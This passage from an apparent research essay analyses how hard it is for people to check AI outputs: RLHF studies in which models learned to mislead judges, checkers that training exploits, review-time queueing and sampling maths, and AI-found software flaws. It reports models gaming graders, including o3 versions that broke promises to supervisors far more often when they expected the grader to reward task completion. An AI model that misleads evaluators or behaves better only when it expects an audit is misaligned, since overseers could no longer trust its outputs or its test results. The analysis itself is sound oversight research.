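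Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the second row of the table with Llama 3.1, a newer model that could process the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and they no longer saw the scores rise while accuracy fell. They didn't see that pattern when they shortened the passages again either, though accuracy then barely exceeded guessing. The original result may therefore depend on more than the missing text.

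*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply in which Wen and colleagues defend the design as realistic. They argue that many companies can't afford to train on long texts and that people with little time can't check long articles. But their human judges had the passage and the scoring model didn't, so the model was a worse checker than the people it stood in for.

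The replication left out the human judges, so we don't know whether the newer model's remaining errors, though fewer, were harder to spot. At 49 percent accuracy, 51 answers in 100 are wrong, and judges who accept 46.7 percent of those let 24 through. At 72 percent accuracy, only 28 are wrong, but judges who accept 70.2 percent of them still let 20 through.

Chandna and colleagues also didn't repeat the programming experiment. They found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off during training, but would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some separate evidence. Training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80 percent, and made empty rhetoric, unverified claims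 and other misleading language more common. Neither result includes a measurement of checking time, so the size of the effect on current models is unknown.

### Training for solutions that are easy to check

Training can also make outputs easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which reports the OpenAI experiment with 45-second checks, begins by showing how outputs can become harder to check even when nobody is trying to fool a checker. The researchers trained a model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. It began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible, though the answers were often right.

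OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes training a model with a reward that depended only on the answer, so training did not favour readable reasoning. People judging the resulting solutions became slower and less accurate, making nearly twice as many errors as they did on less optimised solutions.

Kirchner and colleagues then added a much smaller model as a checker. In one role, the larger model had to write correct solutions that the smaller one would accept, and in another, incorrect solutions that it would accept. Training on both kinds made the smaller model harder to fool in the next round. The process made people quicker and more accurate at checking solutions from the first role, although no human had taken part in the training.

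The final model kept about half of the accuracy gain that came from training on correct answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 60 percent accuracy for the final model and 80 percent for the model trained only on correct answers.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how long the work takes. Suppose a person needs 100 minutes to do a task and redoes it whenever the AI fails. Dropping from 80 to 60 percent accuracy adds an average of 20 minutes of rework per task, so clearer solutions have to save at least 20 minutes of checking. At GDPval's checking fraction of 0.27, the check would have to shrink from 27 minutes to 7. A smaller saving could still be worthwhile if people also missed fewer errors when checking the clearer solutions.

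Kim and Lee avoided the loss by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution so that a weaker model could check it. The solver was right 57.0 percent of the time and the rewritten solutions 56.9 percent, while their version of the single-model method reached only 22.3 percent. They didn't test the rewritten solutions on people, which is the only way to find out whether a clear explanation of a wrong answer exposes the mistake or makes the answer more convincing.

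Used badly, the same pressure could make errors harder to catch. The role that wrote incorrect solutions made subtler mistakes with each round, and people seemed to get worse at spotting them. The decline in spotting mistakes comes from a flawed pilot in which ten judges saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. The method also needs problems with known answers, which are scarce in the work where people most need help checking.

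### When the checker is a program

Developers now do much of their model training with automatic checkers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the mistakes these checkers make. A checker's error rate matters less than whether a model can learn to cause the errors. In one study, researchers reversed the scores on a random 40 percent of questions, and the model still reached 72 percent accuracy, compared with 76 percent with correct scores. In another, the checker wrongly accepted any answer with a particular feature. The model learned to include that feature, and its accuracy ended at 0.6 percent instead of 86 percent.

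A test on a fixed set of outputs would therefore miss the greatest danger, because a flaw that is rare in the test set can become common once training rewards it. A checker can also get worse without anyone training against it. Gupta and Joshi cite one that rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17 percent from stronger ones. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but people reviewing the answers this checker accepts would receive 83 of every 100 wrong answers from them, compared with 32 from weaker models.

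### Models that act on what they expect the grader to reward

So far, training has shaped outputs to suit one particular checker, but a model might also learn a more general habit of working out what a grader rewards and providing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this habit in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training.

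They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise:

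| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version broke the promise almost as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards finishing. Most of its gap therefore comes from breaking the promise far less often after reading that the grader rewards honesty. If such a model recognised an audit as a test of honesty, it could do much better in the audit than in ordinary use.

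Later versions also sided more with the grader against users or company leaders on neutral choices of coding style, on average across 14 evaluations. Their preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. To test the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models they had trained to please one known party. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time.

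These were unreleased versions. The experiment covers only coding tasks and doesn't measure how long anyone would need to catch the broken promises. But it suggests that changing the checker after training may not bring checking time back to its earlier level, because the model may adjust to the new check.

### The same training can give different checking costs

A checker can skip most of the work when a model admits it has failed. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles 20 times with the same procedure, rewarding only correct solutions. The resulting models all solved between 34 and 49 percent of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26 to 90 percent.

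Two of these models could each solve 42 puzzles in 100 and score the same on a puzzle-solving benchmark, yet one could leave 43 failures for the checker to discover and the other only 6. The effort needed to check one version of a model may therefore be a poor guide to the effort needed for the next, even if the developer makes no deliberate changes. Feng and colleagues made the models admit failure more consistently by penalising them for drifting from their original behaviour after a failure, though the smallest models then solved fewer puzzles.

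### Which measured costs carry over

Estimates of verification time and expertise are safest to apply to outputs shaped to pass the check when the check covers everything and doesn't depend on how convincing the output is. Reading the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes the same time however a model found the proof, and a persuasive style doesn't affect whether the kernel accepts the proof. This holds only if people settled the statement beforehand. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal-proof benchmarks that reported thousands of issues, including statements that were true for trivial reasons. If the AI also writes the statement, training could shape the statement too.

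Checking every figure in a financial brief against the original filings should also take about as long after training as before. Random sampling also keeps its stated chance of finding an error if the AI can't predict the sample and the checker can recognise an error on sight. Neither condition holds for obfuscated arguments, in which every step may look sound.

Estimates that depend on the usual mix of errors are much less safe to rely on. They include GDPval's 109 minutes, Fagan's inspection rates, the share of flaws that journal reviewers find, and the benefit of AI assistance for non-experts. The models tested in GDPval already had some training on human ratings, but not on ratings from the experts who graded them. More training could make such checks slower or, as Kirchner and colleagues found, faster, so the existing figures are neither a minimum nor a maximum.

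People may spend about as long checking a newly trained model's outputs as they did before, even if their checks become less reliable. Wen and colleagues' programming judges worked only 3 percent longer after the model was trained but accepted 62 percent more of the wrong programs. An organisation that timed its reviewers before and after a model update could measure nine minutes both times and conclude that nothing had changed. To learn how many errors the reviewers missed, it would also need experts to recheck a random sample of the new model's approved work, spending much longer on it than the reviewers did. Planting errors that resemble the old model's mistakes wouldn't be enough, because training may have removed those kinds of mistakes.

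## Which tails matter most for oversight

Experts don't have time to recheck every output closely, so organisations have to decide which rare cases they should spend time on. The time tail consists of outputs that take very long to check, and the expertise tail of outputs that very few people can check. The undetected tail consists of errors that no ordinary check finds, and the consequence tail of errors that do enormous damage.

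One output can belong to several tails. A flaw in a new encryption scheme might take a month to find, require one of a dozen specialists and expose millions of people's data. But the tails need different remedies. Hiring more reviewers shortens a queue but doesn't help catch an error that none of them would recognise.

### The time tail

To work out how slow checks affect a team, we can conveniently assume that checking times follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow the bell-shaped normal curve. This is plausible because checking times can't be negative and a few are much longer than the rest. If the median is 30 minutes and σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm, is 1.5, about two thirds of checks take between 7 minutes and 2 hours 14 minutes.

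mean = 30 × e^(σ²/2) = 92 minutes

95th percentile = 30 × e^(1.645σ) = 354 minutes

The slowest 5 percent of checks take 44 percent of all the hours. The fastest half take only 7 percent, so a tool that made them instantaneous would save very little time.

Slow checks also delay everything behind them. For a single checker who takes outputs in order, with outputs arriving at random, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before a check begins:

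average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + C²)/2 × mean checking time

Here ρ is the load, the share of the checker's time spent checking, and C is the standard deviation of checking times divided by their mean. If every check takes the same time, C is 0. For the lognormal distribution, C² is e^(σ²) − 1, or about 8.5, so the average wait is about 9.5 times as long as when C is 0.

At a load of 80 percent, outputs wait an average of 3 working hours if every check takes 92 minutes. If check times are lognormal with the same mean, the average wait is 29 working hours, or more than three and a half working days. The checker is equally busy in both cases, but with lognormal times an output is more likely to arrive while the checker is partway through a very long check.

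The results depend heavily on σ:

| σ | Mean | 95th percentile | Hours taken by the slowest 5% | Average wait, compared with constant times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 min | 155 min | 26% | 2.7 times |
| 1.5 | 92 min | 354 min | 44% | 9.5 times |
| 2 | 222 min | 805 min | 64% | 55 times |

We can't yet tell from review data which row is closest. If times to merge were lognormal, the medians and 90th percentiles that Li and colleagues published would imply a σ of 2.2 for vLLM and 2.4 for SGLang. However, some lognormal curve fits any median and 90th percentile, so these figures can't show whether the times are lognormal. Most of the time to merge is also probably waiting. A better test would need the active minutes of several hundred checks. A pilot of 20 checks would often mislead, because it has a 36 percent chance of including none of the slowest 5 percent.

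The formula also assumes that the checker finishes every check. A person with a three-day backlog may start to skim, which shortens the queue but lets more errors through.

### The expertise tail

Averages across a team can hide a shortage of one person's time. For example, a team might have 200 hours a week to check 100 new reports. Anyone on the team can check 97 of them in an hour each. The other three take ten hours each, and only one colleague, who has 20 hours a week, understands them. The team needs 127 of its 200 hours, so it seems to have enough. But the specialist's backlog grows by 10 hours a week, and after a year a new report of this kind would wait six months.

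Mathematicians faced a version of this problem when they needed referees for AI-written proofs, and open-source software has it too. EDK II is open-source code that most hardware makers use to build firmware, the software that runs first when a computer switches on. According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), EDK II's networking package has had no designated maintainer since mid-2023.

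When a project has maintainers, AI submissions can use up their time. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer program with many billions of installations. In the talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) says that each report takes hours to days to assess, and that better reports take longer. Fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* that a Linux Foundation survey found low-quality AI submissions affect large projects most. Maintainers of those projects now rank burnout as their top concern. If some of them quit, even fewer people will be left to do the work.

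### Showing that an error is rare

An organisation might want to show that an AI system makes some dangerous error in fewer than one in 10,000 outputs. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random outputs contain no such error is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np), which falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below p therefore takes about 3/p error-free checks, or about 30,000 for a rate of one in 10,000.

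Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 checks with no errors found. At GDPval's average of 109 minutes each, those checks would take 54,500 hours, or 27 people working full time for a year. If the checkers find one error, they need about 47,000 checks in total.

These figures assume that every check is perfect. If each check catches an error only 24 percent of the time, as untrained reviewers did in the *BMJ* trial, a clean result is weaker evidence, so the number of checks needed rises to 125,000. If the checkers can't recognise the error at all, no number of clean checks is enough.

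Lijo uses the same rule to decide when to stop checking. In the example with a threshold of 0.85 percent, a firm needs 352 clean drafts before it can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below the threshold. That is feasible for routine work. But the result applies only to that kind of task and that version of the model, so a model update can mean restarting the count.

### How long software flaws stay hidden

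Security flaws are among the few errors that go undetected but leave a long record, because developers keep the history of their code. Once someone finds a flaw, researchers can look up when it first appeared. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) did this for 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects, estimating most of the starting dates from the age of the surrounding code. The flaws lasted an average of 1,501 days (about four years) and a median of 1,078. The average was about two years in Chromium, the code behind Google's browser, and nearly eight in the programming language PHP.

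An exponential distribution fitted these lifetimes significantly better than a lognormal one, except for the very longest. The curve is the same as in Koopman's search law, but with calendar time instead of search time. The average lifetime was 1,501 days, so people find about 22 percent of the remaining flaws each year, regardless of how old the flaws are.

In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, Qu (2026) analysed about 124,000 bugs of all kinds in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The mean lifetime was 2.1 years and the median was 0.7. If lifetimes followed an exponential distribution with that mean, less than 1 percent of bugs would stay hidden for over ten years, but 4.2 percent did. The longest-lived bug lasted 20.7 years.

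Bugs that depend on the exact timing of events lasted longest, at 5.1 years on average. One memory leak lasted 19 years. Someone running the right test in a loop could reproduce it in about 20 minutes, but people had no reason to run that test.

GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) reports that a vulnerability typically goes undetected for 218 weeks and then takes 4.4 weeks to fix. The report cautions that its method probably overstates the time to detection, because it counts every version of the software that might be affected. None of these studies recorded how many hours people spent looking, so they don't show whether an old flaw was missed in many careful checks or never checked for at all.

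It is also unclear whether detection is getting faster. Of the Linux bugs introduced in 2010, 0 percent were found within a year, compared with 69 percent for 2022. Qu considers this real progress and credits better testing tools, including fuzzers, which run a program on many generated inputs and check for crashes. But a rate of zero among 1,033 bugs suggests that many early fixes are missing from the data. The 69 percent is probably too high, because it leaves out bugs from 2022 that nobody has found yet. Alexopoulos and colleagues found no noticeable effect of fuzzers on the lifetimes of Linux vulnerabilities.

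### Old flaws that AI found in 2026

AI systems have begun to find flaws that people and their tools had missed for decades. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., April 2026) reports that Anthropic's model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use the flaw to crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, and all thousand runs together cost just under $20,000.

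The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, one of the most thoroughly tested video programs. To trigger it, an attacker has to build a single frame out of 65,536 slices, whereas a frame in real video uses a handful. Fuzzers had fed FFmpeg millions of files without exposing the flaw.

In October, researchers working partly with an OpenAI model found two critical flaws in PHP, which nearly 70 percent of websites use. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the flaws had existed for decades and would let attackers take over a server without a password. A month later, the security firm Calif announced a critical flaw in Java. According to *AI Is Breaking the Entire Structure of Software That Powers the World* (Landymore, 2026), Calif's researcher found the flaw in an hour with an OpenAI model and wrote a working attack in two more hours.

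The unmaintained networking package in EDK II contained an 18-year-old flaw that lets an attacker run code on a server before its operating system loads. The Hacker News reports that Google's AI tools found it in May and an Anthropic model found it independently in September.

These discoveries support both sides of the argument about checking. Years of ordinary checks had left serious errors in place, as Wentworth would expect, but AI systems found them and people could then confirm them, which is what Leike and Christiano would expect. Nobody yet knows how many flaws the AI systems missed.

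The overlap between two independent searches can be used to estimate how many flaws both missed. If one search finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, with 10 in common, the second search found half of the flaws that the first one did. If it also found about half of all the flaws, there are about 30 in total, and both searches missed about 5. The estimate is too low when both searches miss the same kinds of flaw, which is likely if they use similar AI models. Stenberg says curl receives duplicate reports because several people run the same tools.

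### The consequence tail

Rare disasters are easy to leave out of an estimate of how long errors take to fix. Suppose that 999 in every 1,000 errors take 10 hours to fix and one takes a million. The average is then about 1,010 hours. But a firm that reviews its last 100 errors has a 90 percent chance of seeing only 10-hour errors, in which case it would estimate the average at 10 hours.

In Lijo's formula, correcting that mistake lengthens the best check of a draft with a 10 percent error rate from 12 minutes to about 35. The increase is this small, even though losses are a hundred times higher on average, because the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the loss. Guarding against large consequences therefore takes fairly little extra time when checkers can find the error.

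If the checker would never find a fifth of the errors, 2 percent of these drafts will still contain one of them however long the check lasts, at an expected loss of about 20 hours per draft.

It therefore matters whether the most damaging errors are also the hardest to find, and researchers disagree about whether they are in software. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) cites a study of Android in which more severe vulnerabilities lasted longer, but notes that its own results differ. The individual cases from 2026 are also mixed. The EDK II flaw was rated 9.5 out of 10 for severity, while Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily turn the old FFmpeg flaw into a working attack.

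The damage also depends on how quickly people can respond once they know about an error. Some websites, including parts of Wikipedia, went offline while their owners repaired PHP. Booth (2026), in *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster*, describes attempted attacks surging as details of the flaw leaked. Repairs to server firmware are slower. The EDK II fix could take months to reach machines in use, according to Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026). An organisation can reduce the consequence tail without extra checking by keeping backups, limiting what an AI system can change, and making its actions easy to reverse.

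### Which tail dominates for each use

For training feedback, the tail of undetected errors matters most. Developers who train a model on people's verdicts can leave out outputs that take too long to check. Under the lognormal assumption, dropping the slowest 5 percent would save 44 percent of the checking hours, if developers could recognise those outputs in advance. The model would then get less practice at such work, but an error that checkers approve does more harm, because training rewards it and the model may make it more often.

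For someone approving a single high-stakes action, such as a change to the software that controls a hospital's drug pumps, the time tail hardly matters unless the action is urgent, because a six-hour check is a small burden compared with a patient's death. The consequence tail should determine how much effort to put into checking and whether the action needs a safeguard, such as a trial on one pump. A low average error rate isn't enough reassurance, since the hospital's loss depends on this one action.

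The checking capacity needed depends mainly on the time tail if any checker can do any check, and on the expertise tail if not. A manager needs the mean and spread of checking times for each group of people who can do the same checks. The undetected tail adds no checking hours until its errors surface, so a team may keep up with its queue and still miss serious errors.

Which tail matters most for AI research depends on whether an experiment can expose a wrong result. If it can, the expertise tail is probably the main limit, because few people can judge which results deserve a test and whether the test was fair. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, no experiment will reveal the errors that reviewers miss, so the undetected tail matters most. Errors also accumulate as researchers build on each other's work. When people use the results to decide whether a powerful AI system is safe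 to deploy, the consequence tail matters as well.

### Checking a random sample

When there aren't enough hours to check every output, checking a random sample takes the least time. If 1 percent of outputs contain an error, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, whether the AI produced 10,000 outputs or a million. The sample also provides the error rate that Lijo's formula requires. Sampling works well for common errors that do moderate harm, and for noticing that a model has become worse after an update.

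Random sampling is poor protection against a single disaster. If one output in 10,000 would cause enormous damage, a random sample of 300 has only a 3 percent chance of including it. An organisation can instead check every output in a high-risk category and sample the rest, but it needs a reliable way to recognise the high-risk ones. Three hundred clean checks are also weak evidence against an error that the checkers usually miss.

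### Escalating to experts

Another response is to give every output a quick check and send the difficult ones to experts. Openwall (2026) published a triage of Linux kernel vulnerabilities in which AI systems analysed each one with increasing effort, stopping at the first level that was enough.

Escalation can greatly shorten a queue. In the lognormal example, if the checker hands any check that reaches 354 minutes to an expert, the average wait at 80 percent of the original workload falls from 29 hours to 2.4. But the escalated checks each need nearly eight more hours on average, even if the expert can continue where the checker stopped. The experts receive only 5 percent of the outputs but take on a quarter of the original checking hours.

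The main objection is that outputs with convincing errors may never reach an expert. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs have a serious error, and generalists escalate 80 percent of the flawed outputs and 20 percent of the sound ones. Experts then receive 230 outputs. At two hours each, they spend 460 hours instead of 2,000, but they never see ten of the flawed outputs. Experts could also recheck a random 5 percent of the outputs that generalists passed. That would take another 77 hours and find half an error on average, so the organisation might need several batches to learn how much the generalists miss.

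Anthropic's search for vulnerabilities has a similar weakness. Its AI model rates the severity of each flaw, and hired security experts then check the most severe ones by hand. Carlini and colleagues report that the experts' ratings exactly matched the model's in 89 percent of 198 reports. That is reassuring about the reports the experts saw, but they might not have seen a dangerous flaw that the model rated as minor.

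Expert review also takes time. Carlini and colleagues say that the length of the process is one reason maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1 percent of the flaws by April. They add that Anthropic may eventually have to relax its requirement for human review. Delay can be dangerous because an attacker with a similar AI model could find the same flaw while it waits in the queue.

### Refusing work that nobody can check

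Organisations can also turn work away. In October, Google stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in its open-source products after invalid AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). In February, Stenberg had stopped paying for reports about curl after receiving some that described nonexistent functions and crashes that never happened.

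Refusing all AI-assisted work protects reviewers' time, but it also turns away valid work. curl now receives many reports, and most of them are good. If PHP's maintainers had refused all AI-assisted reports, they might have rejected the warning about a flaw that threatened much of the web.

A narrower rule, like Leike's, is to refuse work without evidence that a reviewer can check quickly. For flaws in how a program handles memory, a standard tool can confirm the reported crash. Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 such reports an earlier Anthropic model sent to the developers of the Firefox browser were genuine. Flaws in a program's design often cause no crash, so this rule would exclude some serious ones. In AI research, it would exclude most conceptual work, including some that people may need before they can trust more capable systems.

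Refusing uncheckable outputs also depends on recognising them. Reviewers can see that nobody has time to read a 13-million-line program. But an ordinary-looking report seems easy to check even when it contains an error outside their knowledge, so they accept it.
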